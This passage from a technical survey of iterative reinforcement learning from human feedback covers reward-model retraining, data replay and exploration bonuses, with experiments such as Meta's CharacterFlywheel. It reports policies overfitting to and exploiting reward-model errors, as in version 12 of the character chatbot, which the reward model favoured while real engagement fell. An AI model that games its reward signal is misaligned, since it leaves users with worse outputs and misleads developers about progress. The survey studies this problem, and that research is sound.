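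Restarting the policy does not guarantee better labels. Wolf and colleagues collected labels on the policy's responses at the end of each round, when it had narrowed again. Labels collected early in the round would provide more information about responses that the reward model underrates. Using snapshots, as Bai and colleagues did, is one way to get these labels.

Carrying progress forward in training data instead of in the policy's parameters can reduce the waste. *RLoop* collects varied solutions from the policy as it changes during each reinforcement learning run, then uses them to improve the starting policy for the next run. A later run can therefore benefit from what an earlier one found without inheriting its narrowed final policy.

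### Why didn't retraining make these reward models worse?

Wolf and colleagues' reward models became more accurate over four rounds, whereas Gauthier and colleagues argue that standard retraining leads to alignment collapse, in which it reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Wolf and colleagues' experiment | Gauthier and colleagues' simulation | Gauthier and colleagues' language-model test |
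|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| New labels per round | 1,000 comparisons | 5 scores | 1 comparison |
| Labels kept | From the latest round only to all rounds | Latest 50 in the main run | Only the latest few |
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters, retrained from a base model | About 1,400 parameters in the main run, updated continuously | Last layer only, updated continuously |
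| Policy's starting point | Supervised model, previous policy or a mixture | Previous policy | Previous policy |

The reward model's capacity and its access to past labels probably matter most, since either a bigger network or the full history of labels greatly reduced collapse in the simulation. This happened without ever resetting the reward model, so retraining it from a base model isn't essential.

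The policy's starting point may also matter. Wolf and colleagues saw improvement when they restarted the policy, even if they discarded all the old labels. When they instead continued training the same policy and kept only a sample of the old labels, they saw a failure that looks more like collapse. Continuing the policy while pooling all the labels would help show whether the missing labels or the narrowed policy caused that failure.

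The number of rounds could also explain part of the difference. The simulated policy declined late, so four rounds might be too few to show a decline. But the counts are not directly comparable, because each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds had 6,000 steps of policy training, while each simulated round had 15.

Gauthier and colleagues' language-model test does not contradict Wolf and colleagues' result. It compared standard training with Gauthier and colleagues' method after 500 rounds, but compared neither with the starting model. Standard training could have improved the policy throughout and still done worse than their method.

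### Fifteen versions of a chat model

The longest detailed record is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chat. Meta developed them between January 2024 and April 2025 and released the last eight on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, which Meta measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much active users interacted with them.

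The team trains each version from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, so the policy restarts each time, but the training data preserves much of its earlier progress. For each prompt, an earlier model, sometimes a larger one with 405 billion parameters, writes several responses, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response joins the supervised training data for the next version if its score is high enough. This procedure can also pass on the reward model's mistakes, because a good response that it underrates never enters the data.

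To keep the labels varied, the team removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of conversations and drew some of the responses for comparison from a pool of different models. They also compared how often stock phrases such as "I feel like" appeared in preferred and rejected responses. That comparison would miss a phrase that had spread to every response, but such a phrase would stand out in the model's outputs, which the team monitored after each stage of training.

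Before the public launch, people preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward models overestimated this progress, predicting 53.6% to 57.6%. The small gains still added up, and the win rate against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

After the launch, Nie and colleagues tested each version on randomly assigned users for a week. Seven of the eight releases increased engagement. Version 12 was the exception, with almost no change in how regularly people used it and a 2.9% fall in how much active users did. On prompts from users, the reward model had scored version 12's responses higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model.

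In response, they kept the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%, and treated a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 increased engagement again. The limit may have helped, but the restarts may have too, since version 13 did not inherit version 12's parameters.

These results show that a production system can keep improving over many rounds, at least by its developers' own measure. The team also changed the data, the features and the reinforcement learning algorithm along the way, so it is unclear which part of the process was responsible. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of what users want, since people may spend more time with a chatbot without being better off. Each test compared a new version with an existing one, so the results cannot show whether all the models missed a much better kind of response.

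## Does keeping old training data prevent it?

Developers can keep the comparisons that labellers judged in earlier rounds and the outputs that earlier policies produced. Training on either again is called replay. Replaying old comparisons helps the reward model stay accurate on outputs the policy no longer produces, and replaying old outputs helps the policy keep abilities it might otherwise lose.

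### What old comparisons protect

The example with two responses, A and the better B, shows both the benefit and the drawback of keeping old comparisons. Suppose a badly worded instruction in the first round led labellers to prefer A to B in 300 of 500 comparisons. The fitted reward model then scores A 0.41 points above B, and at β = 0.1 the next policy produces B about 1 time in 59. The developers fix the instruction and collect 1,000 new pairs, of which about 34 compare A with B.

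If they discard the old labels, those 34 comparisons are almost certainly enough to put B ahead. If they pool all the labels, the old mistakes keep B from taking the lead until after the third new batch.

Discarding labels causes a problem one round later, though. The policy now produces B almost every time, so the next 1,000 pairs contain an average of 0.09 comparisons of A with B. A reward model trained from scratch on that batch could easily score A higher again, because the batch contains no evidence that B is better. Pooling prevents this, because the comparisons that B won stay in the training set. This may partly explain why pooling every round's labels worked best for Wolf and colleagues, and why only the full history reliably helped the small reward model in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation.

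### Dataset aggregation

The theory behind pooling comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. A policy trained only on situations the expert gets into has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if such a policy errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its extra loss over T steps can grow as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that bound is 100, as bad as failing at every step.

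Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the policy reaches.
3. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep whichever policy does best in a final test.

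The proof treats the rounds as a game of prediction. In each round the algorithm picks a policy, and its loss is that policy's error in the situations the policy reaches. Training on the whole collection picks the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. If the loss is strongly convex, the average loss of these picks approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. So if some policy can fit the whole collection with error ε, at least one policy in the sequence has an error close to ε in the situations it reaches.

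The extra cost of that policy is at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1 in the example above, the term that grows with T is 1 instead of 100.

Ross and colleagues tested this in two video games. In a racing game, recording more of the expert's laps did not improve ordinary imitation because the laps were nearly identical, while DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., early policies often got stuck against an obstacle, which filled the dataset with near-copies of the same situation. When the expert controlled the character part of the time in early rounds, the final policy got slightly further on average than without this help (3,030 against 2,980). The researchers suggest that more varied data may explain the difference.

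RLHF lacks the most important part of DAgger for this problem, an expert who names the right action even if the policy never takes it. An RLHF labeller can only choose between the outputs shown. For example, when Mario is stuck, the DAgger expert can show that he should jump, while the labeller would be comparing two ways of standing still.

### Optimising against a learned model

In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) extended the theory to a case closer to RLHF. They learned a model of how a system, such as a helicopter, responds to its controls, and then optimised a policy against that model. As with a reward model, the policy tends to move to regions where the model has little data and overestimates how well the policy will do.

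In each round, half of the new data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's flights. The developers refit the model to everything collected so far and compute a new policy. After many rounds, and with enough data in each, the best policy in the sequence satisfies the following bound for any rival policy π′:

cost of learned policy ≤ cost of π′ + planning error + C × H × model error.

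The model error is the lowest error that any available model achieves on the pooled data, and H converts it into a performance loss over the whole task. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often π′ takes some action in some situation and how often the exploration data includes that action in that situation. If π′ does something 10% of the time and the exploration data includes it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 100. If the exploration data never includes it, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

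A method that collects all its data at the start needs a second ratio of this kind, for its final policy. Nobody can know that ratio in advance. Collecting data from each new policy removes the need for this second ratio, but C remains no matter how many rounds there are.

The helicopter experiments show that keeping old data is not enough. Ross and Bagnell compared their method with an earlier one by Abbeel and Ng, which also trains on all the data collected so far but uses the expert only in the first round. In a simulated hovering task, the earlier method improved its first policy and then levelled off. Each round added 100 observations, so by round 50 the expert's flights made up 2% of the data. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of further exploration data. They argue that an even balance between exploration data and the rest is crucial when no available model fits all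 the data, because the fitted model can otherwise be less accurate on a small share of exploration data in order to fit the rest better.

An RLHF pipeline that keeps its first labels but adds only on-policy ones has the same weakness. After 15 rounds of equal size, the first round makes up 7% of the labels.

Replay can fail when the reward model is too simple, as in the earlier example of one-page and two-page summaries. The model's score was w times the number of pages, while the true rewards were 1 for one page and 0.9 for two. Fitting w to equal numbers of old one-page and new two-page summaries gives 0.56, so two pages still score higher. Replay cannot correct this ranking because every positive w scores two pages above one.

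Keeping the old data does reveal the problem, however. The pooled scores of 0.56 and 1.12 are visibly wrong, whereas a model fitted only to the latest summaries fits them without error. Ross and Bagnell describe their guarantee similarly. Either the method finds a good policy, or no available model fits the pooled data and the developers need a better class of model. Diagnosing the problem this way still requires exploration data that covers what a good policy does.

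### How much old preference data do developers keep?

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. In their iterative version, they build new training data for the reward model from the current policy's outputs, then continue training the old reward model on a mixture containing 10% historical data. They also continue training the policy from the previous round and update the reference policy along with it.

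A 10% share of historical data could be plenty if it came from a policy that still produced varied outputs, as in the earlier example of labelling snapshots, but it would add almost nothing if that policy had already collapsed.

Shao and colleagues ran two rounds and found that performance improved significantly on two mathematics benchmarks, mostly in the first round. They do not compare 10% replay with any other proportion when they discuss these results, so the experiment supports iterating but not that specific proportion. The reward model's training data came from checking answers rather than from human preferences, so it probably contained fewer labelling errors than ordinary RLHF data.

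*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a larger share of older and outside data. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data from safety comparisons and open-source datasets. Meta kept the open-source data after finding that it did no harm, and suggested that it might help the reward model generalise and stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The report does not test this separately.

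Old outputs can also be reused in new comparisons. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* pairs each new policy's response with the previous policy's response to the same prompt. To avoid collecting labels, it assumes the newer response is better, and drops a pair only if the previous reward model scored the older response clearly higher.

This assumption could reinforce the error in the A and B example. A reward model that underrates B moves the policy from B to A, the method records A as the winner, and the filter keeps the pair because the same reward model scores A higher. In the paper's experiment, however, the policy's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, so newer responses were probably better in most pairs. Asking people to label the same pairs would keep the contrast between older and newer responses without assuming that the newer ones are better.

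### Old outputs with new scores

Replaying old outputs to the policy creates a problem because their stored scores come from earlier reward models. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this for simulated robots by rescoring the whole replay buffer each time they updated the reward model. They also kept every comparison to train the reward model.

In the A and B example, stored copies of B have a score of 0.2. If the reward model later learns that B is worth 2, rescoring corrects every copy, and the policy can learn from them without producing B again. Without rescoring, the policy would keep learning from these copies to avoid B. Rescoring helps only after the reward model has been corrected, so labellers must still compare A with B.

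Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using 1,400 comparisons labelled by a program. Rescoring significantly improved performance, and letting the robot explore before the first comparisons improved it further. In three walking and running tasks, the method with both techniques and the same number of comparisons matched an agent trained directly on the true reward.

### The rhymes that Llama 2 lost

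A language model can lose specific skills when developers drop older outputs from its training data. Meta trained its first few chat models with rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning on the answers that a reward model scores highest. It trained the third version only on samples from the second. *Llama 2* reports that the models kept improving overall, but that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines.

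Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. It reported considerable improvements and said that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures. The size of the loss is also unknown, because the developers had noticed the poor rhymes by reading outputs.

The report indicates that each version started from the base model. If so, only the second version's outputs carried over to the third, not its parameters, and the skill was probably lost through the data. Restarting the policy would then not protect a skill missing from its training samples.

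This form of replay still leaves out good answers that the reward model underrates, and it can slow progress if old winners are worse than the current policy's answers. Nie and colleagues instead rebuilt the rejection-sampling data for every version of their character chatbot from recent user conversations, to keep the data close to what the current model produces.

### Replaying single answers in GRPO

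Much of the recent work on replay concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

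Standard GRPO uses each answer for one update and then discards it, which wastes rare successes. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store individual answers and reuse some of them. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes new answers, a program checks them, and the algorithm drops groups in which all the rewards are the same.
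2. The algorithm draws half as many stored answers, with probabilities proportional to the square root of the size of their advantages.
3. The policy trains on all the new answers and the stored ones together.
4. The new answers enter the store, and any answer more than 10 steps old leaves it.

In the group of eight, the single correct answer is about 2.6 times as likely to be replayed as any one of the wrong answers. The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table also includes a simpler form of replay, which draws the whole training batch at random from new and stored groups of answers, so some new ones may be left out:

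| Model parameters | Measure | No replay | Random replay | Yoo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Average accuracy | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Solved at least once | 21.3% | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| 1.7 billion | Average accuracy | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 1.7 billion | Solved at least once | 27.9% | 27.4% | 30.3% |
| 4 billion | Average accuracy | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |
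| 4 billion | Solved at least once | 42.0% | 43.3% | 48.9% |

The larger gains are in the share of problems the model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts, which suggests that replay preserved some of the policy's variety. The evidence is thin because each figure averages three training runs, and at 4 billion parameters the gain in average accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model and smaller batches showed no gain.

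Old answers also became less useful quickly. In single runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising the age limit for stored answers from 10 steps to 60 cut the share of problems solved at least once from 32.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the 27.6% without replay. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse than without replay when the researchers drew new and stored answers from one pool instead of keeping all the new answers in every batch, even with the same priorities.

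Yoo and colleagues did not test their method with learned reward models, where it could behave differently. If the reward model greatly overrated a wrong answer, that answer would have a large advantage, so the algorithm would replay it more often. PEBBLE's remedy of rescoring stored data with the new reward model is also harder to apply, because an up-to-date advantage requires a new group of answers from the current policy.

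*ExGRPO* (2025) selects which past answers to reuse, and stops replaying a prompt once the policy answers it correctly every time. This saves effort but doesn't protect against the policy later forgetting how to answer that prompt. *DyJR* (2026) uses past answers only in a penalty that keeps the policy's outputs varied, not as examples to reinforce.

A limit of 10 steps also rules out carrying a success from one training run to the next. *Learning to Adjudicate* (2026), which trains a model to judge how relevant products are to shoppers' searches, keeps up to eight successful attempts per input. It restarts the policy from the supervised model and mixes stored successes with new attempts. If eight new attempts all fail, adding one stored success gives that success an advantage of about 2.8 and each failure about −0.35, so the group provides a training signal it would otherwise lack. If an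 input has no stored success, the policy can learn only from its new attempts.

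## Can the policy be made to explore?

Replay can preserve a good kind of output only after some policy has produced it. Most pipelines rely on the policy's randomness to find new kinds, and Xie and colleagues proved that this can take exponentially long when β is small. Researchers have tried to speed up the search with exploration bonuses, which change what the policy learns to produce, and with uncertainty-guided sampling, which selects which of its outputs labellers see.

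### Optimism where data is thin

Most exploration bonuses are based on a principle from bandit theory called optimism in the face of uncertainty. When the learner has little data about an action, it acts as if the reward were as high as the data allow. If the reward is that high, the learner gets it, and if not, the new data lower the estimate and the learner tries something else.

Suppose labellers give numerical scores that scatter around the true reward with a standard deviation of 1. They have scored response A 100 times, with an average of 1, and the better response B only once, at 0.2. A greedy learner picks A because its average is higher. An optimistic learner compares upper estimates, such as the average plus 2/√n for a response with n scores. These are 1.2 for A and 2.2 for B, so it tries B, and B's average approaches its true reward of 2 as more scores come in. If B's true reward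 had been 0.2, the learner would have produced about four more poor outputs before B's upper estimate fell below A's.

Setting a score "as high as the data allow" is more complicated with comparisons, because they show only the differences between scores. Developers must first choose a baseline to measure the score against, and much of the disagreement in this field is about that choice.

### How XPO makes DPO optimistic

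XPO, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues proposed, uses responses from the reference policy as the baseline. It builds on DPO, whose formula for the reward r(x, y) that a policy π implies ends in the term β log Z(x). This term equals the average reward minus the KL penalty that π would earn if the implied reward were true. Call it V(x), the policy's implied value. For a response ỹ from the reference policy, rearranging gives

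V(x) = r(x, ỹ) + β log π_ref(ỹ|x) − β log π(ỹ|x).

If r(x, ỹ) is the true reward of ỹ, only the last term depends on the policy. The less probable π makes ỹ, the higher the value it implies. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, an optimistic learner should pick the one with the highest implied value. XPO therefore adds one term to the DPO loss and minimises

α × (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over the reference responses so far) + (DPO loss on all labelled pairs),

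where α sets the strength of the bonus. The new term moves probability away from what the reference policy usually writes, as far as the labels permit.

The extra term resolves the stall in Xie and colleagues' proof about online DPO, where the reference policy and the best policy tied because nearly every pair compared the poor action with itself. The reference policy gives the poor action a log-probability near 0, while at β = 0.05 the best policy gives it about −7.5 or lower, so the extra term selects the best policy after a single pair.

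In the A and B example, the bonus helps less. The reference policy produces each response half the time, so on average the bonus favours a policy that concentrates on one response, regardless of which one. After two wins for A and one for B, it pushes the policy further towards A. XPO recovers by drawing the second response in each pair from the reference policy, the fix described earlier.

A formula in the paper explains this pairing. The policy's shortfall from the best policy, π*, is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the average of β log π − β log π* over reference responses, which the bonus pushes down. The second is the policy's error in predicting the reward gap between its own responses and the reference policy's. Pairs with one response from each policy measure this error.

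### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues proved that the best policy XPO finds in T rounds has a shortfall of at most about

K × √(C × log N / T),

where N is the number of policies the model can represent and K depends on the range of rewards. The theorem assumes that one of those policies is optimal.

C measures coverability. It is the smallest number for which some fixed sampling distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. With two actions, an even split achieves C = 2, however rarely the reference policy produces the better one. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, developers needed exploration data that covered good behaviour, whereas here a suitable sampling distribution only has to exist.

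For language models, C could still be enormous, since its only general limit is the number of possible responses. K also grows as exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 5, that factor alone multiplies the number of rounds needed by about 485 million. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex objective, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as β falls.

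Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, XPO was slightly behind plain DPO after the first round (22.1% against 23.3%) and ahead after the third (29.4% against 27.3%). It also avoided most of the drop in mathematics performance that plain DPO showed after the first round. But they warn that a different random seed can change chat results by three or four points, which is more than XPO's final lead.

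### Bonuses that lead to the wrong comparisons

Two other teams developed similar bonuses at the same time: Cen and colleagues with VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation) and Shenao Zhang and colleagues with SELM (self-exploring language models). Both methods treat a whole response as a single choice, while the theory of XPO covers responses built one token at a time. SELM was published without a bound on the number of labels it needs. The bound for VPO applies only to linear rewards and grows exponentially as β falls.

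Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that such bonuses can themselves cause long stalls. VPO measures optimism against a fixed calibration policy but draws both responses from the current policy. Their example has three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The reference policy produces all three equally often, and the calibration policy mostly produces the good one.

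If the first pair misses the good response, no label compares it with the others. The bonus then favours a reward model that scores it at 0 and one of the bad responses at the maximum. The next policy produces almost only bad responses, and comparing them with each other doesn't correct the mistake. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best one for ½ exp(R/β) pairs. If R is 1, that is about 11,000 pairs at β = 0.1 and 240 million at β = 0.05. Xie and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO is weak at ordinary settings, but this one already matters at β = 0.1.

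Pairing with the reference policy, as XPO does, has a different weakness. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes a terrible response, and two much better responses differ by 2 points. Both beat the terrible response almost every time, so the labels hardly show which is better. Li and Yan prove that learning can stall in this way for a number of pairs that grows exponentially with R. This result is weaker, since it guarantees only a 1 in 64 chance of a shortfall of 0.01. It is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which already contains a factor exponential in R.

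Their solution is to measure optimism against the latest policy and to compare responses from the two most recent policies. In the A and B example, if the latest policy nearly always produces A, the bonus can grow only if B's score rises relative to A's. The three original labels are compatible with this, since they are only 2.8 times less likely if B scores one point higher than A than under the best-fitting gap.

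With this scheme, the total shortfall over T rounds grows as T^((β + 1)/(β + 2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1, and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. Li and Yan proved this for a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and did not test the scheme on a language model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also pairs the current policy with the previous one, and adds an explicit confidence bonus to the reward estimate.

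### A bonus that changes nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a more basic problem in the formula from which several of these methods start. That formula trains the reward model to fit the labels and also to make the best achievable value, after the KL penalty, as high as possible. This looks optimistic, but their lemma shows that it leaves the set of learned policies unchanged:

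1. The best achievable value under a reward r is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses.
2. DPO represents each reward by β log(π/π_ref), leaving out the part that depends on the prompt alone. The quantity exp(r/β) then becomes π/π_ref.
3. Averaging π/π_ref over the reference policy's responses adds up π over all responses. The total is 1, and its logarithm is 0.

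The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

The cause is that the zero point for scores is arbitrary. Adding 10 points to every score raises the bonus by 10 without changing any predicted preference. Subtracting the average score of the reference policy's responses prevents this and gives XPO's term, so the lemma does not apply to XPO. Li and colleagues also accept that the bonuses XPO, SELM and VPO use in practice encourage exploration, although they criticise the theory behind them. They show that the uncorrected bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference when some other penalties replace the usual KL penalty.

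Their correction, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), adds a term to the reward that offsets this pull. Under the usual KL penalty, this term is the average, over the reference policy's responses ỹ, of a function that decreases as π(ỹ) rises. They tested −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), and XPO's −log π is another case. They apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, to avoid making good responses less likely.

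These functions use rarity as a substitute for uncertainty. A response may be rare because nobody has tried it, or because the reference policy has already learned that it is bad. The bonus does not distinguish between these cases, so labels are needed to tell them apart.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained two language models for three rounds and measured how often each beat its starting model on unseen prompts. The uncorrected bonus scored the same as plain DPO, as the lemma predicts:

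| Bonus | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Uncorrected | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

The gains are small, and Li and colleagues chose the best-performing of several bonus strengths. The responses were also barely more varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% with plain DPO and 26.9% to 27.4% with GEB.

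GEB helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took mathematics problems that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. After training with plain DPO, the model solved an average of 56.9% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 61.9% to 62.8% after training with GEB. The most direct demonstration of an escape from premature convergence comes from a very simple setting, a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms where the best arm was rare at the start. GEB found the best arm, while plain DPO settled on a worse one.

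### A bonus based on past comparisons

A better measure of uncertainty would take account of what labellers have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with a method called DEPO. It represents each response by a list of 512 numbers, computed from a frozen language model's internal activations. The difference between two responses' lists, ψ, describes what a comparison between them tests. DEPO records past comparisons in a matrix

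V = λI + sum of ψψᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

Suppose λ is 1 and all past comparisons tested the same difference, with a ψ of length 1. The uncertainty about that difference is 1 before any comparisons and 0.1 after 99. A comparison of A with A has a ψ of zero, so it doesn't change the uncertainty about A and B, and B keeps its full bonus no matter how many such pairs a collapsed policy generates.

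In theory, DEPO adds this uncertainty to how far the policy's response is predicted to beat a comparison response, and rewards the policy when the resulting optimistic chance of winning is high. The practical version uses stored responses to avoid sampling new ones. In its printed formula, the bonus rises with the probability of the stored comparison response, whereas the theoretical bonus falls with it. The experiments may therefore not test the bonus analyzed in the proof.

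The proof bounds the preference regret, which is how much more often the best policy would have won its comparisons, summed over all T rounds. Apart from a term that does not depend on the features, the regret grows at most as d√T, where d is the number of features. The factor multiplying d√T grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. If every round's comparisons vary by at least γ in every direction, Zhang and colleagues replace d√T with √(dT/γ) + √d/γ².

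This cannot be an improvement under the paper's own assumptions, though the paper presents it as one. Each ψ has length at most 1, so its average squared variation, summed over all d directions, is at most 1. That means γ is at most 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. The condition also excludes the case that matters most here, a policy that produces only A, because its comparisons have no variation.

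The experiments are more encouraging. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for plain DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for POPO, another exploration method. Its comparisons were also more varied, with the ten most common directions accounting for 59% of the variation between compared responses, compared with 69% for plain DPO. In a programming test with a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium problems, compared with 14.5% for plain DPO. The gain on hard problems was smaller, from 8.7% to 9.7%.

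Zhang and colleagues also found that drawing both responses from the current policy worked better than pairing an older policy with the reference. The average rewards were 0.21 and −2.63, respectively. This fits Li and Yan's warning about weak opponents, although using an older policy could explain part of the difference.

### Using disagreement between reward models

Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models is another estimate of uncertainty. Liang and colleagues (2022) trained several reward models on the same preferences for simulated robots and added the standard deviation of their scores to the policy's reward, with a weight that shrank during training. In the two-room grid described earlier, averaging five reward models kept new policies out of the unfamiliar outer room. A disagreement bonus would instead send the policy there, and labellers could judge the result. The bonus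 would not help with errors that all the reward models share.

For language models, developers can also use disagreement to choose which responses labellers compare. Dwaracherla and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), found that this significantly improved the reward model, but they kept the language model fixed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, included the policy in the loop:

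1. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs.
3. The labeller judges the pair on which the predicted chances of winning vary most.
4. After every 64 prompts, the reward model and the policy each receive a small update.

For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

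Once the policy in the A and B example has collapsed, random pairs give 0.67 useful comparisons per 1,000 prompts at β = 0.1. With 16 responses per prompt, B appears for about 5.4 prompts in 1,000. If the ensemble always selects B when it appears, the same number of labels gives eight times as many useful comparisons. At β = 0.05, the first useful comparison still takes about 560 rounds on average, down from 4,400, because the method does little to make the policy produce rare responses.

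With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that this tenfold reduction would become a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, which is far beyond their data. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on human feedback, not from people.

The saving also includes the effects of frequent updates and of an "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant added to every reinforcement signal. Earlier versions of the online training improved for a while and then collapsed, and the nudge prevented this. Uncertainty-guided sampling alone therefore probably saves less than a factor of ten.

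### How large are the gains from a bonus?

The three bonuses have all had tests on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 starting model, over three rounds, with AlpacaEval 2 as one of the measures:

| Bonus | Plain DPO | With the bonus | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 27.3% | 29.4% | +2.0 |
| GEB, three versions | 25.7% | 24.9% to 28.3% | −0.8 to +2.6 |
| DEPO | 36.1% | 41.6% | +5.4 |

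Plain DPO's results vary by more than 10 points between these experiments, which used different models to supply the preferences. The choice of judge and other training details may therefore matter more than the bonus. Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage of about 2 points for XPO, but Li and colleagues found that it helped one of their two models and slightly hurt the other.

These runs also provide little evidence about premature convergence, because plain DPO was still improving on most chat measures in the third round and so was not yet stuck. A bonus that helps in this situation makes learning more efficient. An experiment testing whether a bonus helps a stuck policy escape would start from a policy that has stopped improving and has a known better alternative.

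### The costs of exploring

Exploration moves the policy towards outputs on which the reward model is least reliable. If labellers judge those outputs soon, they can correct scores that are too high. But if the inner loop runs for thousands of steps first, or training ends before the outputs are judged, the policy may exploit the error, and an exploration bonus then adds to overoptimisation.

Disagreement between reward models about an output is therefore a reason to try that output while labels are still coming in, but to avoid it in the final policy. Developers could give the policy a bonus for disagreement while collecting data, then train the final policy without the bonus. Asghari and colleagues' method already separates the two stages to some extent, because it uses disagreement to choose comparisons and not to reward the policy.

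The KL penalty offers some protection against nonsense if β is large enough. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for a move of 200 nats was only 0.02 points, but at β = 0.1 it would be 20 points. The theoretical case for deliberate exploration is strongest when β is small, which is also when the penalty does least to prevent nonsense.

Exploration also uses up labels on bad outputs. In the example with numerical scores, ruling out one poor alternative took about four extra scores, so ruling out 1,000 separately would take about 4,000. A prompt has far more than 1,000 possible responses, so exploration is practical only if each label also improves the reward model's estimates for many similar responses. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) limits the waste in a related setting by prioritizing uncertain cases that can lead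 to promising ones.

The language-model experiments confirm that a bonus can be too strong. When Zhang and colleagues doubled DEPO's bonus weight, its win rate on general prompts fell from 92.8% to 89.6%, below plain DPO's 91.2%. But when they cut the weight to a tenth, the win rate also fell below plain DPO's, to 90.2%. A very weak bonus should behave almost like no bonus, so variation between runs may explain part of both drops. Li and colleagues found that GEB worked well when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss, and that larger bonuses reduced performance.

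Zhang and colleagues also suggest that exploration caused a temporary fall in second-round scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. But in their results plain DPO fell by 2.1 points and DEPO by only 0.6, which suggests a different cause.

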